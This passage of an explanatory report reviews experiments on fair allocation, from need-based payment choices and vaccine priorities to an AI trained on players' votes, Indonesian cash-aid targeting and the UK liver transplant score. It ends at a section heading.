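The effect was weak. Women's ratings of the three distributions fell by about one point each, which passed only a lenient statistical test, and white men's fell by even less, which could have been chance. But the ratings had little room to fall, because even with the lower poverty line, 42% of students gave one of the three a 0 or a 1. Michelbach and colleagues suspect that dislike of inequality hid some of the students' concern for need.

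Most students combined several principles. They balanced equality against average income, and white students accepted more inequality when effort and ability explained more of it. Students from ethnic minorities did not change their ratings in this way, possibly because they doubted claims about the role of effort and ability. On average, they thought effort and ability explained 61% of income in the United States, modestly below the white students' average of 68%.

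Michelbach and colleagues then compared each student's ratings with six patterns, such as always preferring the more equal distribution. They could classify about three quarters of the students, and 18% of those followed maximin. That is far more than in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sessions, where almost no group chose it. However, Michelbach's students judged alone and had no stake in the outcome. Some of the 18% may also have wanted only a floor, which none of the six patterns represented.

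Desert had more influence in an experiment about pay. Gilgen and Zangger (2025), in *From principles to practice*, asked a representative sample of people in Switzerland to divide a fixed sum for salaries among three imaginary hospital employees. They varied the employees' characteristics to see which ones affected pay. Occupation and dedication to the job mattered most, but respondents also considered need, such as whether an employee had dependent children.

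The respondents also discriminated against women and against men from ethnic minorities. Few people would defend that as a principle, so it would not appear in a survey that only asked which principles people support. An AI trained to copy how people divide salaries would learn the discrimination along with the concern for children.

Neither experiment fully separates need from related aims. Giving money to the poorest person in a group may meet a need, but it also raises the minimum and reduces inequality. *Basic Needs Satisfaction as a Fundamental Distributive Principle* (Dohmen, Meyer and Walkowitz, 2026) reports an experiment in which these aims favour different options. Each of the 446 participants, in Germany and Georgia, chose between three ways of paying a group of five in which the participant was always the second richest.

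Before making this choice, one of the five basic ones, participants read how much a person in their country needs each month to cover the basics. In Germany the figure was €630, about 40% of the median income. The payments were in experimental units of a similar size.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 (the chooser) | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Total | Total shortfall below 630 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
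| A | 2,910 | 1,620 | 1,240 | 430 | 280 | 6,480 | 550 |
| B | 2,510 | 1,720 | 1,640 | 530 | 180 | 6,580 | 550 |
| C | 2,910 | 1,620 | 1,040 | 730 | 180 | 6,480 | 450 |

Maximin leads to A, which gives the poorest person 280. Maximisation leads to B, as does selfishness, because B pays the chooser most. Dohmen and colleagues measure unmet need by adding up how far each person falls below the threshold t:

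total shortfall = max(t − x₁, 0) + max(t − x₂, 0) + … + max(t − x₅, 0)

Under option C, only person 5 is below the threshold, by 450, so C is best by this measure. In each of the five basic choices, the option with the smallest total shortfall was not the best by any of the other standards, which were maximin, the largest total, the chooser's own income and two measures of inequality.

Overall, 34% of participants picked the option that best met basic needs in at least one of their five choices, and 9% picked it in all five. Dohmen and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound, since a person can care about basic needs and still care more about something else. But some of the 34% may have picked the option by mistake. If the 91% who didn't pick it every time had chosen it by accident in about 6% of their choices, that would account for nearly all of the difference between 9% and 34%.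 Mistakes are a less likely explanation for the 9%, because someone choosing at random would have only a 1 in 243 chance of picking this option all five times.

The measure of need is open to dispute. It treats one person who is 100 short as equivalent to ten people who are each 10 short, and option C lifts person 4 over the threshold while leaving person 5 with 180. Helping the person with the largest shortfall first is also a need rule, but someone who followed it would choose A and be counted as a supporter of maximin. Dohmen and colleagues chose their formula to separate need from maximin, so they counted people as supporters of need only if they shared one particular idea of it.

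Small stakes do not seem to explain the results. In Cologne, where 150 units were worth €1, choosing C over B in this example cost the chooser only 67 cents. In Georgia, some experiments involved sums as large as a monthly salary, and concern for basic needs was about as common. This concern became much more common in a repeated game where players had to meet each other's needs to survive together. Even people who had previously been selfish helped, presumably because it was in their interest.

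People are also less willing to meet large needs. Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020) assigned different need thresholds to members of small groups in a laboratory. Many participants considered others' needs, but they met high thresholds less often than low ones, and the rate dropped abruptly once a threshold exceeded an equal share. If three people divide 90 units, for example, someone who needs 25 is more likely to get enough than someone who needs 35. Patients whose treatment costs far more than average have the same disadvantage when other people decide how much of a shared budget each patient may use.

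### Who should get the vaccine first

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to decide who would get the first doses of vaccine. In *Citizens from 13 Countries Share Similar Preferences for COVID-19 Vaccine Allocation Priorities*, Duch, Roope and colleagues (2021) asked 15,536 adults to choose among imaginary people who might get the vaccine first. The respondents lived in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Colombia, France, India, Italy, Spain, Uganda, the United Kingdom and the United States.

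Each respondent saw eight pairs of possible recipients and chose which person in each pair should have priority. A computer randomly assigned each recipient's age, occupation, income, risk of dying from COVID-19, and risk of catching and spreading it. This method is called a conjoint experiment. Because the characteristics vary independently, researchers can estimate the effect of one by comparing how often people choose recipients with and without it. If respondents chose low-income recipients 55% of the time and high-income ones 45% of the time, a low income would raise the chance of being chosen by ten percentage points, averaged over the other characteristics.

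This has an advantage over asking people to agree with principles, because a respondent who gives the dose to a teacher can't also give it to a pensioner. Respondents also find it harder to give only respectable answers when five characteristics change at once. But the recipients were imaginary, and the answers didn't affect any respondent's own place in the queue.

Respondents gave priority to health workers and people at high risk, as most official plans did. They also favoured a broad range of other key workers and people with lower incomes. These preferences were similar in most of the 13 countries, and among people with different incomes, levels of education and political views. Respondents also generally wanted governments alone to distribute the vaccine, so that nobody could pay to get it sooner. They disagreed more about whether vaccination should be compulsory, and opinion was highly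 polarised in some of the richer countries.

The agreement on priorities is impressive, given how much people in different countries disagreed about luck and merit when they divided a bonus. One possible reason is that several principles lead to the same choice. A nurse is more likely to be exposed to the virus, has done something for others that people may want to reward, and can treat more patients if she stays healthy. A respondent who cares about need, desert or the largest total benefit could therefore choose her, and the choice wouldn't show which of these mattered. Similarly, the choices don't show whether people favoured those on low incomes because they thought poverty was itself a reason to help, or because they assumed that poor people live in crowded homes and can't work remotely.

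Respondents' reasons for putting nurses first would matter if circumstances changed. If all nurses were already immune from past infection, respondents who wanted to protect them from danger would no longer have a reason to put them first, but those who wanted to reward them would still have one.

An average effect can also be the opposite of what most people prefer. Suppose 30 out of 100 respondents always choose the person with the lower income. The other 70 slightly prefer the person with the higher income, but income decides their choice only when the two people are otherwise evenly matched, which happens in a tenth of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, other characteristics decide, and these 70 respondents choose the lower-income person half the time. Low-income recipients then win 30% + 70% × 45%, or about 62% of the choices, although 70 of the 100 respondents would favour the richer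 person when all else is equal. A health service that turned such averages into priority scores would give extra weight to the people who care most about each characteristic. That may be a reasonable way to settle a disagreement, but it is a different rule from following the majority.

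## A redistribution rule an AI learned from players' votes

People usually vote on rules that somebody has already written. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead trained an AI to search for a rule that most players of an investment game would vote for. The resulting rule pays people according to what fraction of their own money they contribute. New players preferred it overall to three rules based on political philosophy and to the decisions of trained human referees. But where inequality was greatest, most of the poorer players preferred one of the philosophical rules.

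### Three ways to pay back a common fund

Four players played ten rounds online. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. A computer picked the richer player at random, and each player's amount stayed the same throughout. Each player privately decided how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule determined how much each player got back. Players could earn up to £8.

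Player i has an endowment of eᵢ coins and contributes cᵢ of them, a fraction ρᵢ = cᵢ / eᵢ. C is the sum of the four contributions and P is the sum of the four fractions. Koster and colleagues compared three standard rules.

| Rule | Payout to player i |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 1.6 × C / 4 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 × cᵢ |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1.6 × C × ρᵢ / P |

For example, Rosa might have 10 coins and Sam, Tom and Uma 4 each. If Rosa contributes 5, Sam 4, Tom 2 and Uma nothing, the 11 coins grow to 17.6.

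| Player | Endowment | Contribution | Strict egalitarian payout | Libertarian payout | Liberal egalitarian payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Sam | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Tom | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Uma | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, Uma ends the round with 8.4 coins, including the four she kept, while Sam has 4.4. Players get back 0.4 of a coin for each coin they contribute, so they earn most by contributing nothing. In an experiment with 756 people, contributions under this rule fell from round to round. Under the libertarian rule, players get back 1.6 coins for each coin they contribute, and contributions rose. But Rosa then earns more than Sam, who gave everything he had, because she was lucky enough to start with more.

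The liberal egalitarian rule holds people responsible for what they contribute but not for what they started with. Rosa and Tom each gave half of their coins, so they get the same payout. But Rosa puts in 5 coins and gets back only 4.4. Even if all four players contributed everything, she would receive 8.8 coins, less than the 10 she could have kept. Full cooperation benefits the richer player only if the others have more than 5 coins each. In the experiment, poorer players with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but the richer player's contributions did not rise, so there was less to share.

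### Training against simulated voters

Koster and colleagues trained their AI on simulated players because training it on live ones would have taken far too many games. They used data from 4,809 earlier ten-round games to build the simulated players, which were neural networks that learned to predict a person's next contribution from everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts.

The simulated players also had to vote. In pilot experiments, the best predictor of people's votes was their payout relative to their endowment. The researchers therefore added up yᵢ / eᵢ over the ten rounds, where yᵢ is the player's payout, and compared the totals under two rules. If the total was higher by d under rule A, the simulated player voted for A with probability

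1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Two extra coins over a whole game raise this probability from 50% to 80% for a player who gets 2 coins a round, but only to 57% for a player who gets 10. Training therefore favoured the poorer players for two reasons: there were three of them, and each coin they received won more votes.

The rule-maker was another neural network. It received each player's endowment and contribution in the current round and produced four shares that added up to 100%. It had no memory of earlier rounds, which made its rule easier to describe. Koster and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself by trial and error to earn more reward, in this case votes. Each of the 10,000 updates compared simulated games under the current rule with games under the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament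 among many mixtures of the standard rules. The researchers then tested the result on new people, added those games to their data and repeated the process.

In the final tests, people played a practice game with equal sharing, then ten rounds under each of two rules. They saw the rules only as referees A and B, with no explanation of how they worked. They then voted on which rule to use in a last, shorter game. If three of the four players chose A, the group had a 75% chance of getting it, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The results are therefore counts of individual votes, not of groups where a majority won.

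### Contribute half or get almost nothing

The learned rule paid people according to the fraction of their own endowment they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. The liberal egalitarian rule also pays according to that fraction, but its payments fall only gradually as people contribute less of their endowment.

The table shows the learned rule's share of the vote against each rival. The "rational" rule was trained the same way, except that its simulated players adjusted their contributions to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people.

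| Coins per poorer player | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 66% | 46% | 55% |
| 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% | 51% |
| 6 | 63% | 61% | 58% | 67% |
| 8 | 69% | 59% | 52% | 64% |
| 10 (equal) | 71% | 62% | 65% | 48% |
| All groups | 66% | 63% | 55% | 57% |

These percentages come from the vote counts in the article's chart. The vote totals in its text are slightly higher in some conditions, so the shares there are lower, such as 60.8% against the libertarian rule.

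The result against the liberal egalitarian rule depends heavily on the groups where everyone started with 10 coins. In those groups, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian formulas give identical payouts, so the 62% and 65% in that row come from two tests against the same rule. When players started with different amounts, the learned rule won 711 of 1,372 votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, or 52%, so the AI had improved only slightly on an existing philosophical idea.

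*Deep mechanism design*, a review by Tacchetti and colleagues (2025), suggests why the learned rule did well among equals. The rule over-rewarded people who contributed a lot, which presumably showed them sooner that contributing was worthwhile. That helps in a ten-round game whose rules nobody has explained. People who already understood the rule might not have needed the extra reward, so the rule's lead might have been smaller among them.

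The simulated voters predicted real votes only roughly. An earlier version of the paper, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), reports that the simulated voters gave the learned rule between 51% and 52% of their votes against the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality. Among real people, the learned rule's share ranged from 46% to 65%.

Koster and colleagues also compared the AI with people who had the same goal. They trained 61 former players to divide the fund, practising on simulated voters for up to an hour, and paid them £2 for every vote they won from real players. In these games the richer player had 10 coins and the others had 4. The learned rule won 138 of 219 votes, or 63%. The human referees were less willing than the AI to give a low payout to a richer player who contributed little of what they had, and they gave poorer players too little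 for contributing most of theirs.

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers delayed the AI's decisions by typical human times, since players might have preferred a faster referee. The human referees were still at a disadvantage, because they practised on only a few games while the AI trained on millions. The result shows that the AI could beat briefly trained amateurs, which is a lower standard than beating experienced negotiators or tax officials. Players also didn't know which referee was human, so their votes don't show whether they would accept a machine in that role.

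### One richer player and three poorer ones

Majority voting can harm minorities, and in this game the richer player was always outnumbered three to one. The vote counts can be split between richer and poorer players. The table covers only groups with unequal endowments, and its last row covers only those where the poorer players had 4 coins.

| Rival | Richer players who preferred the learned rule | Poorer players who preferred the learned rule |
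|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 44% | 72% |
| Libertarian | 22% | 77% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 56% | 50% |
| Rational | 71% | 56% |
| Human referee | 45% | 69% |

The learned rule beat the libertarian rule because the poorer players outvoted the richer ones. Nearly four in five richer players would have preferred to keep the full return on their own contributions. Both groups voted partly out of self-interest. When the researchers questioned players after the vote, players' views on which referee would be better for them individually best predicted how they had voted. Their views on fairness and on what was best for everyone also predicted votes, though less strongly.

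Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, but reply that the danger is smaller here because disadvantaged people outnumber advantaged ones in real income distributions too. They also suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's goal, much as constitutions limit what a majority can do. The first reply covers only a rich minority. In a company with many well-paid employees and a few badly paid ones, a vote-seeking AI would have an incentive to favour the well-paid, and none of the votes in the study came from a group with three rich players and one poor one. Adding protections is reasonable, but somebody has to decide which minorities to protect and how much, and that can't be worked out from the votes.

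The rational rule partly tested this danger. In unequal groups it paid mostly the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less money for everybody, and the rule lost the overall vote. Koster and colleagues conclude that people do not want a rule that serves only the poorer majority. Counted separately, the votes of richer and poorer players support this where inequality was mild. But where the poorer players had only 2 or 4 coins, they were almost evenly divided, with 106 of 219 votes for the learned rule, and the richer players' votes decided the result.

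Economic power protected the richer player. The fund depended on that player's 10 coins, so a rule that discouraged the player from contributing left the others with less. A minority whose members have little to contribute, such as people who are seriously ill, would not have this protection, because the others would lose little without their contributions.

The rule-maker is designed to treat players identically if their endowments and contributions are the same, so it cannot learn to give player 2 nothing just for being player 2. It can still treat players differently because of their endowments, which is how it favoured the poorer ones.

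### What the players could not ask for

None of the players in the game had needs to pay for. Suppose Uma has to spend 3 of her 4 coins on medicine. She can contribute at most a quarter of her endowment, so the learned rule would give her almost nothing, just as it would if she had kept the 3 coins out of greed. If she had no coins, the liberal egalitarian formula would require dividing zero by zero. In the European survey, most people supported taking care of the poor regardless of what they give back, but players in the game could vote for a rule that did this only if it also paid everyone equally.

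The game also made everyone's endowment visible. A tax office can usually see what people pay but has much more trouble finding out what they could have paid. If Rosa could hide half of her 10 coins, she would seem to have contributed everything, and she would receive 7 coins instead of 4.4 under the liberal egalitarian rule. The learned rule would have the same weakness, because it also depends on the fraction of their endowment that players contribute. It may therefore work better for a shared project in which everyone's resources are known than for a national tax system.

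All the players lived in Britain or the United States, and the researchers collected no other personal information about them. Luck alone determined the players' endowments in the game, and the learned rule largely cancels their effect. The rule might be less popular in China, where most people in the bonus experiment left a lucky winner's money alone. But the players voted mostly for their own benefit, and poorer players anywhere may like a rule that pays them more.

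Each group compared only two rules, so the study cannot show which rule people would have picked from a longer list. Pairwise votes can go in a circle, with a majority preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Koster and colleagues found no such circles when simulated players voted on mixtures of the standard rules. But all those mixtures depended on contributions and endowments, and none guaranteed a minimum income, which was the most popular choice in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sessions. Players also could not discuss the rules or propose their own, unlike the students in those sessions.

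Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name "Democratic AI" for a method they regard as experimental economics combined with machine learning. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original experiment, concede much of this in their review, accepting that training on votes leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. Koster and colleagues had said from the start that they were proposing a way to discover policies and that elected people should decide whether to adopt them. On that reading, votes in the game are evidence that a rule may be popular, but they don't give anyone the authority to impose it.

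### Learning without a chosen rival

The researchers had chosen the rule that the AI trained against, and a different one might have changed the result. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) removed that choice. They began with a random rule, had each group play two games under it, and asked players to vote for the game they preferred. Players usually had a preference because people behaved differently in each game. The AI learned from these votes and then trained by competing with copies of itself. The team tried the improved rule on new groups and repeated the cycle seven times.

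The final rule was similar to the earlier one, although it came from about a quarter as many games. It became stricter during training. In groups where the poorer players had 8 coins and contributed 2, a richer player who contributed nothing received about 17% of the payout after the fourth cycle and 6% after the seventh. New players gave the final rule 54.3% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. Two training methods led to much the same rule, which makes it less likely that the choice of opponent produced it. However, both methods used the same game, so both leave out whatever that game leaves out.

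Under this approach, people have to live with unfinished rules while the AI learns. That is harmless in a game played for a few pounds but could be cruel in a welfare system, so Balaguer and colleagues suggest excluding harmful rules in advance or starting with simulations.

Simulations also have a problem that Tacchetti's review describes as a paradox. Researchers need realistic simulated people to find a good rule, but real people may behave differently once they live under that rule, in ways the simulation's data doesn't cover. Repeated cycles reduce this problem but do less to prevent deliberate manipulation. If people know that an AI will learn from their behaviour, they can change it to influence the rule, for example by contributing less until the AI offers them more.

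Researchers can also skip the votes and choose the goal themselves. The review describes the AI Economist, a system that set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise total income multiplied by a measure of equality. The original version set tax rates above 50% on all incomes and up to 80% on low ones, which few voters would accept. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) added elections to a similar simulation. A hundred language models played workers with invented biographies, and at the end of each tax year they voted to keep or replace the model that set the taxes. The elections raised the simulation's measure of social welfare. But the researchers chose how to weight that measure, without a human vote. They divided each worker's utility by income, so the utility of a worker on $20,000 counts five times as much as that of one on $100,000.

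### A simpler rule that players liked better

A later experiment used human players again but trained the AI to maximise their total earnings instead of their votes. In Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, a manager handed out flowers from a common pool of 200 to four players. They could keep what they received or return some of it, and returned flowers grew by 40%. If the pool ran out, the game was over. The standard rules gave player i

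w × R / 4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ / C

where R is the size of the pool, cᵢ is what the player returned in the last round and C is what all four returned. With w = 1 everyone gets an equal share, and with w = 0 shares are proportional to what people returned.

Equal shares usually emptied the pool, because players could keep everything they received and still get more. Proportional shares created poverty traps. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so they had nothing to return and were permanently excluded. No game under this rule lasted all 40 rounds with all four players still taking part.

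Players earned about 150% more under the AI's rule than under the proportional one, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.2 instead of almost 0.4. When people kept everything, the AI usually excluded them for only one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full. The AI had no instruction to reduce inequality, but equality was useful because players need something to invest before they can contribute. The votes in the first experiment had led to a harsher penalty for holding back than this goal did. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) reports a related result from simulated networks, where poorly connected members needed protection from poverty traps and highly connected ones had to give up part of what they accumulated.

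The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated the AI's, using the formula above but letting w depend on the pool, with w = (R / 200)²². When the pool is full, everyone gets an equal share. At 190 flowers, about a third of the allocation is equal and the rest proportional, and at 150 nearly all of it is proportional. Compared directly with a retrained version of the AI, the simple rule produced somewhat lower total earnings but divided them more equally. Players rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again.

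The explanations players received may account for part of that preference. The researchers told players that the simple rule would share widely when there were many flowers and favour those who had returned the most when there were few, but said only that the AI aimed to make all players as much money as possible. Players may have liked the simple rule because of how it divided the flowers, because they knew what to expect, or both. An experiment that explained both rules in equal detail, or explained neither, could separate these reasons.

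## Formulas in use: cash aid in Indonesia and livers in Britain

Players in these games could vote on a rule or say whether they would play under it again, a choice that poor households and transplant patients rarely get. In Indonesia, a formula for cash aid identified poor households slightly more accurately than villagers did, by the government's measure of poverty, but villagers were happier with their own lists of who should get the aid. In Britain, deaths on the waiting list fell after a survival score began to rank patients for donated livers, but younger patients waited longer, and many of them thought the score unfair.

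### Walls, motorbikes and a string of names

Most poor Indonesians work without payslips, so officials can't easily check their incomes. In 2005 and 2008, a national programme paid about $10 a month to some 19 million households. The World Bank estimated that 45% of the early money went to households that were not poor, and that 47% of poor households got nothing. People protested, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

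Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the Indonesian government to test three ways of choosing who would get cash aid in 640 neighbourhoods, each in a different village (*Targeting the Poor*, 2012). Recipients got a single payment of about $3, slightly more than a day's wage. The researchers set the number of payments in advance, so the methods differed only in who got the money.

In 209 neighbourhoods, officials used a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's consumption from things that are easy to observe. They went door to door and recorded 49 items, such as the material of the walls, whether the household owned a motorbike and how much schooling its head had. Statisticians had calculated a weight for each item from earlier surveys, and the households with the lowest estimates got the money. On average, the formulas accounted for only 48% of the variation in consumption.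 For example, a family whose main earner has just fallen ill may still look well off because it lives in a large house.

In another 214 neighbourhoods, residents decided at a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room to represent a scale from poorest to best-off. He drew cards with the households' names in random order, asked who was better off than whom, and placed each card on the string. The households nearest the poor end got the money. In the remaining 217, residents ranked households the same way, but officials then visited the lowest-ranked ones, one and a half times as many as there were payments, and used the formula to choose among them.

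The researchers had already surveyed what 5,753 of the households consumed. They counted an error whenever a household consuming less than about $2 a day per person got nothing, or one consuming more than that got money. The table gives the average for the formula and adds the estimated effect of each alternative.

| Measure | Formula | Villagers' ranking | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
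| Complaints in the comment box, per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Complaints to the neighbourhood head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Residents who thought the list left out a poor household | 57% | 38% | 59% |

The formula's advantage of three percentage points passed only a lenient statistical test, and no method was very accurate. Even the formula missed 52% of poor households. A lottery for the same number of payments would have been wrong about 44% of the time, so the formula avoided only about a third of those errors.

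Villagers made most of their extra errors near the poverty line and were no worse than the formula at identifying the very poor. In a simulation with monthly payments the size of those the national programme had made, the poverty rate fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with either alternative. The gap between the formula and the alternatives could easily be chance. The villagers' method cost $110 per village, including the value of residents' time, compared with $153 for the formula.

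### What villagers meant by poor

The researchers found little sign that the villagers were less accurate because local leaders steered money to their friends. To test this, they limited half of the meetings to a few people picked by the neighbourhood head, such as teachers and religious leaders. There were no more errors in these meetings than in the open ones. Where villagers made the ranking, leaders and their relatives were less likely to receive money than under the formula. Fatigue may explain some of the errors, since villagers were more accurate with the first cards than with the last, though this difference could be due to chance.

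Alatas and colleagues conclude that the main reason was a different idea of poverty. Before anyone in the villages had heard of the programme, residents had privately ranked some of their neighbours from poorest to richest. The lists from the meetings correlated with these rankings at 0.75, compared with 0.51 for the formula's lists. The meeting lists also matched people's ratings of their own poverty better.

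Among households that consumed the same amount per person, villagers tended to rank widows' households as poorer and those with connections to local leaders as richer. They also considered larger households better off, presumably because people who live together can share costs. Alatas and colleagues think villagers were judging how much a household could earn and how well it could survive bad luck. Villagers did not penalise families who spent a lot on tobacco and alcohol, although the research on deservingness suggests people are less willing to help those who cause their own hardship.

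Villagers' private rankings contained information about consumption that the formula missed, so errors in judging consumption are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The higher satisfaction could come from the names on the list or from villagers having made the list themselves. Residents were just as satisfied when only a few leaders had attended the meeting, so taking part in person was not essential. The mixed method's lists were closer to the private rankings than the formula's were (0.65 against 0.51), yet residents were no more satisfied with them. If only the names mattered, satisfaction should have risen at least a little. Residents may have resented that the formula could overrule them, since the facilitator had told them about this check at the start of the meeting.

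Both sides in this dispute agreed that aid should go to those in need, but disagreed about what need is and who should decide. A government could settle the first disagreement by training its formula to predict villagers' rankings instead of consumption. The results of the mixed method suggest that this might not satisfy people who also want the final say. A trial could test this by allocating aid according to the formula's predicted ranking in some villages and the villagers' own ranking in others.

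The satisfaction results are also limited because the researchers interviewed residents about the lists only in Central Java, and people may tolerate a neighbour's mistake more easily when $3 is at stake than when a monthly income is.

### Later trials and phone records in Togo

Later trials agree more about accuracy than about satisfaction. *Targeting the poor*, by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, reports on a second Indonesian trial, which compared the formula with community ranking and with self-targeting, in which households had to apply for aid. Self-targeting reached poorer people than the formula and cost less to run, while community ranking again identified the poor less well.

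*Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2021) also found that a proxy means test was best at identifying households with low consumption in Niger. But people there considered all the methods legitimate and slightly preferred formulas. Some of the community selections were also manipulated. The payments came from a national programme, so people had more to gain from influencing the choice than in the Indonesian trial. Villagers' preference for their own rankings may therefore depend on how much money is at stake and how much they trust the people doing the ranking.

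In Togo, the government used machine learning to direct emergency cash during the COVID-19 pandemic. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how researchers surveyed a sample of people about their living standards, trained a program to estimate poverty from patterns of mobile phone use, and applied it to other subscribers. This method left out 4% to 21% fewer of the poor than the geographic alternatives the government had considered, but 9% to 35% more than methods that depend on a full register of households, which Togo did not have. The researchers also checked whether errors fell more heavily on some social groups than on others. Such checks can't establish whether recipients thought phone records a fair basis for aid. It's much harder for villagers to dispute an estimate based on a widow's calls than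 a neighbour's judgement that she isn't poor.

### A score for each patient and each liver

At the end of March 2025, 584 adults in the UK were on the active waiting list for a liver, according to the British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026). Before 2018, transplant centres received livers from their own part of the country and generally gave them to the patients in greatest need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the system, then introduced a national ranking for most adults. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims: more years of life from the available livers, and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

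Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two statistical models behind the ranking. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list and the other how long they would survive after a transplant. The difference is the Transplant Benefit Score:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

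The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient, such as age and type of disease, and seven about the donor, so a patient's score can change from one liver to the next. Suppose two patients could use the same liver. The numbers in this example are invented but close to typical predictions for each age group.

| Patient | Age | Days with the liver | Days without a transplant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
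| Joan | 65 | 1,600 | 260 | 1,340 |
| Adam | 30 | 1,570 | 860 | 710 |

The scheme offers the liver to Joan. Her doctors can decline it if it doesn't suit her, in which case the offer goes to the next patient.

*The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that researchers had simulated three national rules before the change. Ranking by need favours the patient who would die soonest without a transplant, ranking by utility favours the one who would live longest with one, and ranking by benefit favours the one whose life a transplant would extend the most. In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life overall.

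The score decides who receives a liver in only some transplants. Patients who would die very soon without a transplant come first, whatever their score. The scheme covers only livers from donors whose brains have died. When a donor's heart has stopped, the liver still goes to a transplant centre, which picks the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports about 6,600 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. In about 2,400 of them, a little over a third, the liver went to a patient the scheme had named by score.

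### The five-year limit

This formula counts at most five years of life after a transplant, however long the patient would actually live. Suppose Adam could expect to live another 30 years with the liver and four without it, while Joan could expect 12 years with it and one without. Adam would gain 26 years and Joan 11, so a rule that maximised years of life would choose Adam. With the five-year limit, Adam's gain falls to one year and Joan's to four, so the formula favours Joan.

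A patient group pointed this out in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote its warning in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, along with the developers' reason for the limit, that longer follow-up data were not readily available. This objection was about how the score measured years of life saved, so the group could raise it and still accept the scheme's aim of saving them.

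The limit also makes the ranking depend mainly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant. Most patients who receive one survive for five years, so predicted survival with a liver is about 4.5 years for nearly everyone. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that a score meant to measure benefit mostly measures need. In an interview for BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, the transplant authority's chief nurse, Olive McGowan, defended the scheme by saying that it must "transplant those who are most in need".

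Even that principle doesn't settle the case, because the answer depends on the period over which need is measured. Joan is worse off over the next five years, because she will probably die first. But Adam is worse off over a whole life, because he would die in his thirties without the liver and she has already reached 65. The same distinction supported giving the last ventilator to the younger patient in the veil-of-ignorance study.

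Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60. BBC News reported that the gap had since grown to 156 days. Longer waits don't prove the score is wrong, because people who can survive longer without a transplant will wait longer under any rule based on urgency. But the patient charities' joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), quotes a stronger finding, that some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease.

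A longer time limit might help young adults less than the example of Adam suggests. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had received a transplant with those who had not.

| Age | Years with a transplant | Years without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 12.6 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| 30–49 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 50–69 | 11.1 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
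| 70 and over | 6.5 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

The youngest adults gained less than the middle groups because they also lived longer without a transplant. But the averages count survival only up to a fixed limit, so they leave out some of the years young people could gain. Patients who received a transplant may also have differed in other ways from those who didn't. The figures give little support for strongly favouring patients over 60, but they don't support simply putting the youngest first either.

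### Cancer, drink and an unbearable itch

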